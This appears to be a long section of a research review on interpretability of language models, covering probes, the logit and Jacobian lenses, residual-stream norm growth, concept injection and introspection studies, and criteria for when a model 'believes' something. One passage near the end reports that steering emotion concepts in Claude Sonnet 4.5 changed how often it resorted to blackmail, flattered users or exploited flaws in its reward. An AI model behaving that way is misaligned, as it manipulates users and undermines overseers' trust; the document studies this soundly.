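In Llama 3.2 3B, the final MLP widened this gap by about 7.5 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention widened it by about 9 points and its MLP by another 8. Datta and colleagues describe these changes as suppression of the correct answer, but the gap can widen while the correct answer becomes more likely. For example, if the last layers only make the model more likely to answer with a digit, the probability of the wrong answer "1" might rise from 2% to 60% and that of the correct answer "2" from 1% to 30%. The gap would grow from 1 point to 30, even though the correct answer became 30 times as likely. The wrong answer would still be twice as likely as the correct one, so the difference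 between their logits would not change.

Restricting the measurement to wrong answers adds to the problem, because the gap must then be positive at the final layer. Measuring the same components on correctly answered prompts would show whether they act against correct answers or push towards a default such as "1". The study also reports average gaps, not how often the correct count was ahead at an earlier layer, so it doesn't establish that the correct count was ever ahead.

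Activation patching gave some evidence that late layers override correct answers. Restoring one late attention head's clean activation in Qwen2.5-3B made the correct answer less favoured, with a restoration score of about −0.10 to −0.15. But the researchers did not test whether weakening this head or the final MLP improves the model's counting. Their results support the more modest conclusion that the models encode information about letter counts, but their last layers often make little use of it in producing an answer.

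### Causal direction and yes-or-no answers

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compared probes with the model's answers to questions about cause and effect. It used 80 items from the CLadder benchmark in which the text supports a claim that goes against common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe only on items where the text and common sense agree, and applied it to the last token of the prompt, where the model also gives its answer.

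Across nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the direction the text supports with at least 96.9% accuracy. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35.0 to 52.5% of the time. Probes trained on random labels averaged 64 to 69% accuracy, so memorisation explains only part of the probe's success.

The logit lens gave a very different result from the probe. Even at the best layer for each model, its accuracy on these items was between 50.0% and 58.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Unlike the right move in the chess puzzles, which led in the network's own output format before losing its lead, the right answer here never had a reliable lead, so there is no evidence that later layers overrode an earlier answer. The information may be present without the model having turned it into an answer, as with answers that a probe ranks first but the model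 never generates.

It is also uncertain what the probe detects. Its training data pair questions of the form "does X cause Y?" with their reversals, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels partly coincide with the question's format. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on layer 16 scored 99.4% on the 80 items, but only 50.6% and 60.6% on two sets of questions from another benchmark. A probe on layer 24 scored 84.4% and 91.3% on those two sets. The layer 16 probe's near-perfect score must therefore depend heavily on features specific to CLadder's questions.

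Ding and Zhang's data don't fit well with their description of the models' answers as reverting to common sense. Qwen2.5-7B was right on only 53.7% of the items where common sense gives the correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "yes" to all 80 other items, so they scored 47.5%, the share of those items for which "yes" was correct. A bias towards one word explains these models' errors more simply.

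The researchers also intervened on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Using 30 pairs of commonsense questions, they removed the main direction that separates a question from its reversal. This eliminated 96% of the KL divergence between the model's outputs for the two questions. Removing a similar direction taken from nonsense questions eliminated 32%, and removing a random one had almost no effect. The output therefore depends on this direction, but changing the direction's strength, even well beyond its usual value, changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

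Another test used 42 items that the model had answered wrongly. For each item, the whole activation at the last position was replaced with one from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% when the activation came from a random question. Only the output stage comes after this layer, so the patched run repeats the answer to the other question, and 57% is how often that answer was also right for the original item. The result therefore doesn't show that later layers had overridden a correct answer.

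Changing the answer format had a much larger effect. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", labelled A and B, it was right 98.8% of the time. The correct option was always A, so a preference for that letter could have inflated the score. But that preference can't be the whole explanation, because A was also always correct when the options were "Yes, X causes Y" for A and "No" for B, and accuracy was then below 40%.

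The gap between probe and answer also disappeared in a more controlled test. Ding and Zhang wrote 144 simple items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations, and both the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's yes-or-no answers were right on every one. The failure on CLadder therefore seems to depend on how a question presents the evidence and asks for the answer. Ding and Zhang attribute the failure to the yes-or-no format, and that explanation fits these results better than the idea that a late component reverses a correct answer.

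## Contributions too small to matter in a large residual stream

In case (c) of the toy example, the rest of the network pushed towards the competing token. But a contribution can become negligible even when nothing opposes it, because everything else in the residual stream is much larger. This is a tempting explanation for null results in late layers, where the stream is usually largest.

### How the stream grows

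When a component adds its output c to the stream h, the squared norm (the norm is the vector's length) becomes

‖h + c‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·c + ‖c‖²

The stream's norm shrinks only if c points against h strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last one. If c is at right angles to h, the middle term is zero and the norm still grows. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, work out the case where the stream starts with norm 1 and every component adds an orthogonal vector of norm 1. After n additions the norm is √(1 + n), compared with 1 + n if every vector pointed the same way.

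Because most current language models normalise the stream before each read, a design called "pre-norm", components receive its direction but not its size. An orthogonal contribution turns the stream by an angle of

arctan(‖c‖ / ‖h‖)

A contribution of norm 10, perpendicular to the residual stream, turns a stream of norm 20 by 26.6 degrees but a stream of norm 100 by only 5.7 degrees. To turn the larger stream by 26.6 degrees, the contribution would need a norm of 50. Training could give late layers larger weights to compensate, but weight decay penalizes large weights.

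As the stream grows, contributions already in it also become smaller after normalisation. Suppose normalisation scales the stream to length 1. Just after the first of these contributions, the stream's norm is 22.4, so the contribution has length 0.45 after normalisation. If the stream's norm then grows to 100, the contribution's normalised length falls to 0.10. A neuron that activates only above 0.2 would respond to the contribution early on but not later.

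Later layers can partly offset this shrinkage by amplifying what they read. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 pretrained language models and found that the learned gains, which multiply each coordinate after normalisation, tend to grow with depth. They interpret the gains as encoding each layer's position, but larger gains would also counteract some of the shrinkage.

Equal contributions from an early and a late layer have equal direct effects on the output. The early one can affect the output more only because more components can read it while it is still a large part of the stream.

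### Late layers in Llama 3.1 70B

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the norm of each layer's output relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

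They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the output of each later layer:

change = ‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

Here u is what the later layer adds to the stream in the intact run, and u′ is what it adds when the earlier layer is skipped. The score is the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so a low score means that even the most affected token changed little. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later layers' contributions much less than skipping one in the first half.

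But the second-half layers were about as important as the others for the model's predictions. When Csordás and colleagues skipped these layers only at earlier tokens, the predictions for later tokens changed very little. They conclude that the layers refine the prediction for the current token in largely independent steps. This is as expected from the arithmetic above, because a small contribution barely changes the direction that the next layers read but remains in the sum that the output matrix reads.

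Not all models follow this pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, late layers contributed more than early ones. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) reports similar tests on 26 protein models from seven families. Late layers generally had weak effects on later computation, but in the ESM3 family the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers.

### Does norm growth make late layers weak?

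Several recent studies tested whether controlling the stream's norm makes late layers more useful. Figliolia and Millidge built a network that keeps the stream's direction and norm separate and scales each contribution to the current norm. At five depths from 18 to 40 layers, with the number of parameters held roughly constant, it had a lower loss than ordinary transformers, by a margin that grew with depth. In the shallowest pair of models, the new network's stream had a norm about 120 times smaller than the transformer's. The total angle through which the layers turned the stream grew roughly in proportion to depth in the new network but levelled off in ordinary transformers.

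*SiameseNorm* (2026) describes another design that keeps the main stream's size stable, and reports that removing a layer from this design raises the loss more than removing one from a pre-norm model. Both results suggest that norm growth weakens layers, but both designs also change other things. For example, Figliolia and Millidge's network makes each contribution orthogonal to the stream and adds a gate that controls the contribution's size.

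A smaller residual stream doesn't by itself guarantee that layers have more effect. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, counted a layer as useful if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%. When they doubled the depth of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from 16 to 32 layers without adding parameters, the share of useful layers fell from 75% to 53%. They also trained models with increasing weight decay, which steadily reduced the variance of the final residual stream. As weight decay rose from 0 to 0.1, a score for how strongly layers affect later ones improved from 0.25 to 0.31. At 1.0 the variance was lower still, but the score fell to 0.20. Very strong weight decay also damages the model in other ways, so this drop doesn't show that the smaller stream weakened the layers' effect.

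Srivastava and Kanan instead let the stream grow even more. Their method adjusts how strongly each layer reads from and writes to the stream according to the layer's depth. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the final stream had four times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model's, or about twice the norm, but the loss was lower. In narrow models, the loss kept falling almost steadily as depth increased to 512 layers, whereas the pre-norm model stopped improving after 256. Late layers can therefore be useful even when the stream is large, provided that they can write correspondingly large contributions.

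How layers access earlier outputs may matter more than normalisation. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten architectures with about 400 million parameters each, making the networks narrower as they added layers. The table compares a standard pre-norm network with the two architectures that benefited most clearly from depth. In "attention residuals", each layer reads a learned weighted average of all earlier outputs instead of their sum. "Hyper-connections" replace the single stream with several streams that the network learns to mix. The last column gives the share of layer pairs in which skipping the earlier layer changed the later layer's output by more than 45%, counting only skipped layers in the last three quarters of the network.

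| Architecture | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strong effects on later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% |

Architectures that changed only the normalisation, including one designed to limit the growth of the stream, had about as few strong effects as the standard network. This is evidence that norm growth is not the whole explanation. It could still play a role, because a weighted average also stays bounded where a sum would grow. The evidence best supports the conclusion that a contribution's effect depends on its size relative to the stream and on other features of the architecture.

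### Small contributions with large effects

A contribution's relative norm doesn't determine its effect on the output, because the output matrix is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. With the scale factor held fixed, the direct effect on the margin is proportional to

‖c‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the contribution and the direction that separates the two tokens' scores. A contribution of norm 2 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8, while one of norm 40 with a cosine of 0.02 scores only 0.8. The second is 20 times as large but has less than half the effect. The same applies to any later component, which may respond strongly to a small contribution and ignore a large one.

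Contributions that are small individually can also matter together. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes a possible regime called ensemble averaging, in which adding layers reduces error just as averaging a larger number of noisy estimates does. Removing one of 40 such layers would hardly affect the result, but removing 30 would affect it noticeably.

Layers can also look inactive when they are not, because the stream's states before and after them are similar. Suppose the stream starts at zero and every layer adds a vector of norm 1 that is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The cosine similarity between the states after layers 20 and 25 is then √(20/25), or about 0.89, even though each of the five layers after layer 20 added a new direction.

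Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define a measure that equals the number of layers if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. They prove that orthogonal contributions of equal size give a value below 2, however many layers there are. Fifteen of the 16 language models they tested scored even lower, largely because their layers' contributions were correlated. But models with random weights scored in the same low range, so a low score mostly reflects that layers add to a shared stream and is not evidence that the layers do nothing.

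### A few very large dimensions

Some of the stream's norm may come from a handful of coordinates. In 2024, Sun and colleagues found "massive activations", more than 3,000 times the average size, in language models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that in pre-norm models a coordinate can grow very large without much altering what the next block computes, provided that block's weights compensate for how much normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates.

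These coordinates distort both relative norms and cosine similarities. Suppose two stream vectors both have the value 100 in the same coordinate, and their remainders are orthogonal and each have norm 10. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, but 0 without the large coordinate. A new orthogonal contribution of norm 10 turns either vector by only 5.7 degrees. If the next component does not read the large coordinate, however, that contribution is as large as everything else the component reads, and turns that part of the stream by 45 degrees.

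The residual stream is often largest at the first token in a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the norm at the first position peaked at about 310 times its usual size. The model's effective depth was 24% below the value for orthogonal contributions when they averaged over all positions, as they did by default, and 41% below when they measured only the second position. For Gemma 3 12B, the default effective depth was 17% above the orthogonal value, but it fell below that value when they scaled every token to the same norm before averaging.

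### Activation plateaus

Even a change in a direction that later layers read may have no effect if it is small. In 2024, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues described "stable regions" in the residual streams of language models. Moving an activation within a region hardly changed the output, but crossing a boundary changed it sharply. A plot of the change in output against the activation's distance from its normal value therefore starts with a plateau before it rises. The regions became more distinct during training and in larger models.

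Suppose the output stays the same on a plateau that extends 10 degrees in every direction from the current residual stream. Removing a contribution of norm 10 that is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, which has norm 100, turns the stream by 5.7 degrees and leaves it on the plateau. Removing four such contributions, all orthogonal to one another, turns it by 11.3 degrees and moves it off the plateau. Ablating any one of the four alone would have no effect, and gradients would be close to zero, although the output depends on the four together.

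### Checking whether size explains a null result

The first step is to measure how large the contribution is for the components that might read it. The ratio ‖c‖ / ‖h‖ gives a rough answer, but large coordinates that nothing reads can make it misleadingly small. A better measure applies the reading component's weights to both vectors:

relative size = ‖Wc‖ / ‖Wh‖

W is the matrix, including the learned gains, through which the component reads the stream. Researchers should calculate this for each token, look at the first token separately, and compare the result with the results for other components in the same layer. If the contribution is a substantial part of what later components read, its size is unlikely to explain the null result.

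A contribution that is small relative to the residual stream may have no effect because of its size, or because nothing reads its direction. Multiplying the contribution by 2, 5 and 10 helps to distinguish these explanations. The output should start to change in the way expected for the concept if the contribution was merely too small, but stay nearly the same, apart from the effects of normalisation, if nothing reads the direction. Random vectors of the same norm serve as a control, and repeating the test just before the output stage guards against cancellation by later layers.

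Removing several small contributions to the same concept together tests whether they matter jointly, as they would on a plateau.

Another test is to compare tokens. If a contribution has no effect because the stream is too large, its effect should be greatest on the tokens where the stream is smallest. Figliolia and Millidge grouped stream vectors that pointed in similar directions and found that their norms still varied. In their 18-layer transformer, the 10th percentile was 0.72 times the group's average and the 90th was 1.30 times, so the same contribution is about 1.8 times as large relative to the stream at the 10th percentile as at the 90th.

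## Concepts a model holds while writing about something else

A language model's activations can represent a concept unrelated to the text the model is writing. The concept may have almost no effect on the next token, because the text alone determines which token is right. It can still affect what the model writes several sentences later, or how it answers a different question.

### Copying a sentence while "thinking" about a word

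In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude models to copy a sentence and, while writing it, either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. Every prompt included an instruction to write nothing else, so the correct output was always just the sentence.

To measure how strongly a model represented the word, Lindsey built a concept vector for it. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums", recorded the residual stream h at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

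v = h(aquariums) − average of h(other words)

He then calculated the cosine similarity between v and the stream at each token of the copied sentence, layer by layer:

similarity = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors of unrelated words provided a baseline. In every model, the similarity was above this baseline when the model was told to think about the word, and lower when it was told not to. In most models, it was still slightly above the baseline when the model was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had about the same effect as the direct instruction, but a passing remark such as "I often think about aquariums" had a much weaker effect or none.

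In Opus 4.1, the newest model Lindsey tested, the similarity fell back to the baseline by the final layer, but in the Claude 3 models it stayed above the baseline. Lindsey calls a representation that fades this way "silent" and one that persists a "motor impulse".

Lindsey concludes that a silent representation has effectively no effect on the output. He infers this from the cosine similarity between the residual stream h and the concept vector v, since the experiment did not remove the concept and measure the change. The similarity can also fall without any erasure, because it drops as the norm of h grows, even if the component of h along v stays the same. Lindsey suggests something like this for Opus 4.1, whose confident prediction of the next token may be large enough to make everything else in the stream small by comparison. Reporting the component along v, h · v / ‖v‖, alongside the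 similarity would help to distinguish erasure from growth in the norm.

### Fourteen open-weight models

In July 2026, other researchers repeated the experiment on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. All 14 represented the word above the baseline when prompted to think about it. The gap between the "think" and "don't think" prompts showed no clear trend with model size, though each family had too few models to rule one out. For Gemma, the researchers first had to subtract the average activation, because a few massive activations dominated the similarities.

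Silent representations were clearest in the largest Qwen models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, and absent from the Tulu models. They also varied by word. In Qwen3-14B, the representation of "mirrors" faded by the last layer, but the representation of "denim" did not.

The replication found little sign that a persistent representation pushes the model towards saying the word, despite the term "motor impulse". Under either instruction, the Qwen and Gemma models gave a high probability to copying the sentence correctly, though the researchers excluded the final token from this measure. At that token, models told to think about the word often predicted a comma or something similar, which would have let the text continue. The instruction therefore affected the output at the end of the sentence, but this doesn't show that the concept's representation caused the effect.

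The researchers also tested whether confidence about the next token explains the fading. For each word, they compared the layer where its representation declined with the layer where the model became confident. Confidence usually came first, as the explanation requires, but the two layers were only weakly correlated across words, and the correlation was significant in only two models.

Lindsey suggests that a simple attention mechanism could explain these results. Some attention heads probably carry a little information about earlier words to every later position. An instruction to think about something could tag the relevant tokens as worth attending to, so that these heads carry more information about them. Models already need a mechanism like this to write about a topic when prompted. It doesn't require them to represent their own internal state, so the results may not be evidence of metacognition,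 in which a model monitors that state and adjusts it to follow the instruction.

The replication favours the tagging explanation, because even models with fewer than a billion parameters show the effect. This evidence is indirect, since neither study traced the attention heads involved. A more direct test would identify the heads that bring "aquariums" to the copied sentence and check whether the instruction's effect disappears when their attention is held fixed.

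### The Jacobian lens

Lindsey's method requires the researcher to choose a word in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to search the whole vocabulary. Their Jacobian lens finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate the matrix

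J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The derivative describes how the final residual stream at position t′ responds to a small change in the stream at layer ℓ and position t. E is an average over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Applying the lens to an activation h gives a probability for every token:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J_ℓ h) )

W is the output matrix, "norm" is the usual normalisation before it, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens. Averaging over later positions lets the Jacobian lens pick up words the model is not about to write, and averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one text. The method also gives each token a direction at each layer, which researchers can add, remove or swap for another.

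In one example, the prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and the model only counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", until the last few layers, where it showed the next token of the count. The words about introspection could just be associations with the prompt. "Halfway" and "done" are more informative because they track the model's progress and appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

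In a stronger example, the model was instructed to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed the intermediate result, "nine", and then, at later layers, the answer, "seven". The model wrote neither number. Across many such prompts, the target concept almost never appeared in the lens unless the model was instructed to think about it.

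### Inert for one question and used for another

These readings don't show whether the model uses the concepts. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the direction for "French" in the tokens of the question that followed. The table shows the effect for one passage.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
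|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches languages | Yes | Yes |

Over eight passages, answers to the questions about the language and its speakers changed on essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the lens readings for all the tasks. A researcher who tested only the continuation would have concluded that this representation has no effect on the output.

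The swap shows only that continuing the Spanish passage doesn't depend on this direction. The model presumably represents the language in other ways too, and the continuation may depend on those. The researchers also split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part made up of Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. When the model had to name an item it had "thought of", swapping the lens part put the new item among its five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

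The researchers found a similar imbalance for prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the model answered 6 instead of 8 when the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in its internal representation. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the lens part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into the lens directions.

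### Which tasks survive suppression

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed these representations in general. They removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the intact model was likely to write next. They compared the effects on 14 tasks.

Even the strongest suppression had essentially no effect on five tasks: answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On seven others, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the researchers left intact: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, combining facts in several steps, translating, and writing sonnets. When combining facts took two steps, accuracy dropped from near the maximum to near zero.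 Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which fits the idea that a model doesn't need to hold a result internally once it has written it down.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the lost abilities as those that need "higher-order thinking". Task format may also explain part of the pattern. Summaries, translations and sonnets require many tokens, so small errors can build up, whereas the five surviving tasks mostly require choosing or copying a short answer. But format can't explain the whole pattern, because trivia questions and two-step facts also have short answers.

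*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They mainly question whether these form a single workspace, as the title claims, or a collection of representations that reach the rest of the network by separate mechanisms. Because the lens selects directions that influence later words, their unusual influence is not surprising.

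They also point out that the lens only has directions for single tokens, so it could miss a concept such as "sheepdog", which may take several tokens to write. The suppression may therefore have left in place concepts that the model relied on for the tasks it could still do.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. His team confirmed the core claims, but when recalling a fact took several steps, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The representations of the two may point in similar directions, as those of "France" and "Paris" plausibly do, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. This overlap is less likely to explain the results in Sonnet 4.5, because swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic did not replicate,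 which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes by his team or to the weaker model.

### Injected concepts that fade before the output

Researchers can also insert a concept and ask the model about it later. Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading a prompt about injected thoughts. The model mentioned lightning only at the point in its reply where it had to say what the thought was. The same procedure worked in most trials with other concepts.

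In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter version with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept such as "death" or "music" into the middle layers during the first exchange of a conversation, where the model's reply was fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it had detected an injected concept. Any trace of the concept had to come from the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens.

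The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But the logit lens showed a clear difference between injected and normal runs from about layer 48 of 64. In the injected runs, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. When the prompt included an explanation of how a transformer can access its earlier states and a summary of Lindsey's findings, the final probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

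It is unclear how much the accuracy of this information mattered. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", after a passage of meaningless text, gave the highest accuracy, 84% (chance is 50%). In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. The vague question is also easier to answer without detecting an injection, since the concept only needs to influence the model.

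Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not identify what weakens the signal in the last layers. One possible cause is a learned tendency to deny having unusual abilities. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that removing directions associated with refusal raised detection in Gemma 3 27B from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the removal had only made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, the two rates should have risen by more similar amounts.

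### Testing for an effect anywhere

A concept that disappears by the last layer can still be available to later tokens, because they read the keys and values from each layer, not the final state. If "aquariums" is strongly represented two-thirds of the way through the network, later tokens can read it from there. Lindsey's copying experiment measured the concept only while the model copied the sentence, so it can't show whether the concept would have affected later text.

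This also suggests how to show that a concept at a given position has no effect anywhere. The position can influence the text only through its next-token scores and its keys and values. If removing the concept changes none of these, the concept cannot affect the answer to any later question. In practice, removing it will nearly always change the keys and values slightly, so the researcher has to test whether those changes affect the output.

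For the copying task, this could work as follows:

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ only in the word to think about, such as "aquariums" and "bicycles", and have it copy the same sentence.
2. Replace the keys and values for the copied sentence in the first run, at every layer, with those from the second.
3. Continue the conversation with unrelated text, with tasks where either word could influence the answer, and with a direct question about the word.
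4. Repeat the test with attention to the original instruction blocked, because otherwise the model could simply look the word up there.
5. Compare the predictions at every later token with and without the replacement, using the same continuation and a threshold for a negligible effect chosen in advance.
6. Inject a concept that the model is known to report, to check that the test can detect an effect.

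Replacing the keys and values at every layer matters because the network may restore a concept that was removed in only one place. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example from Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing a concept's direction from the second pass alone changed none of the answers, because later passes reconstructed it. Removing it from every pass changed 29% of them.

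The follow-up tasks need to include ordinary writing as well as direct questions, because the two can depend on different representations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. When they swapped the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the model's answer about the length of a line changed from 46 to 65. The swap did not change where the model broke the line when it continued the passage, although that also requires tracking the line's length.

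## When one may say that a model knows or uses something

Sonnet 4.5's representation of line length affected its answers but not its line breaks. It would be wrong to say the model doesn't use this representation, but misleading to say it uses it to write. "Use", "know" and "believe" describe the role a representation plays in a network, and philosophers have proposed conditions for applying these words. Some machine learning researchers require less and count information as knowledge even if it never affects the output.

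### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state is enough like a belief that it is useful to call it one. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as offering them a bet, don't work on a system that can't receive a payout. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

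A belief representation should be accurate. A probe that uses the activations to classify sentences as true or false should be right about settled facts that the model could be expected to have learned, such as the capital of France. Accuracy alone is too weak a test, because other properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth on almost any usable set of sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein used sentences with negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly", to test truth probes of a kind that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negated sentences.

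Coherence means that the readings fit together. If the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading. The same method should work on compound sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the representation should mark exactly one of "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" as true, although no one knows which is. But what is widely believed is also fairly coherent, so a representation that passes these checks may track common belief instead of truth.

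Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across topics. A direction that separates true from false claims about numbers, but not about cities, fails this criterion. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the best direction for truth differed even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity in current models.

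The last criterion, use, requires that the output depend on the representation as one would expect of a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day, but recommends a newspaper after a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". That would be evidence of use. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the expected change depends on what the model is doing. A model that is trying to deceive someone needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but will give different answers.

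A representation that doesn't affect later computation can be accurate, coherent and uniform, but it fails the criterion of use. There is then also much less reason to require accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein want true beliefs to help explain why a model performs well, and a representation that has no effect can't help explain that.

Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the opposite pattern. Zare (2026) applies the four criteria to them in *Functional Emotion Without Character*. Use has the best support, because steering these concepts changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in its reward. Coherence has partial support, and uniformity has not been shown. Accuracy has no clear counterpart, since an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false. Zare calls the steering results strong evidence of causal use, but only in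 a weak sense, because they don't show the coordinated effects on attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of an emotion.

### Representation and the possibility of error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a more general account, which covers any property of the input and not just truth. She gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

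- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform a particular task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

An activation meets the information criterion if some probe can predict the property from it on new inputs. To test for use, researchers reduce the activation's information about the property while leaving other properties nearly unchanged, then check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Consider a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses the subject's number, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it has changed tense but still distinguishes singular from plural.

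Harding requires that removing a concept stop every plausible probe from detecting it, not just the probe that found it. Otherwise later layers may still use the concept in another form, in which case a null result is a false negative. Jiang's networks, which stored the same quantity along several directions, show how easily this can happen.

Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting the activation and checking whether the output improves. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that it represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing that representation from verb to noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

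An unread concept meets only the information criterion. Removing it makes nothing worse, and correcting it makes nothing better.

Correlation alone doesn't determine what counts as an error. If a direction tracks plural nouns 95% of the time, the other 5% could be mistakes, or the direction could track something slightly different from plurality. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises this problem for accounts based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It argues that a real representation must be capable of error "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter to mark the mistake.

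A unit's causal role can help determine when its value is wrong. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares two pairs of objects. One unit is 1 if the first pair match, another is 1 if the second pair match, and the output is 1 if the two units agree. Suppose the first pair are different shapes and the second pair are two smiling faces. The units are 0 and 1, so the output is 0. Forcing the second unit to 0 changes the output to 1, which would be right if the faces differed. The forced value is wrong because the circuit uses that unit to represent whether the second pair match, and they do.

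Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees that a representation must carry information and play a causal role, but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. A person who reads a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map and are just using it incorrectly. Similarly, a network can use correct information and give a wrong answer, as in the chess puzzles where look-ahead raised the probability of the right move but other influences outweighed it.

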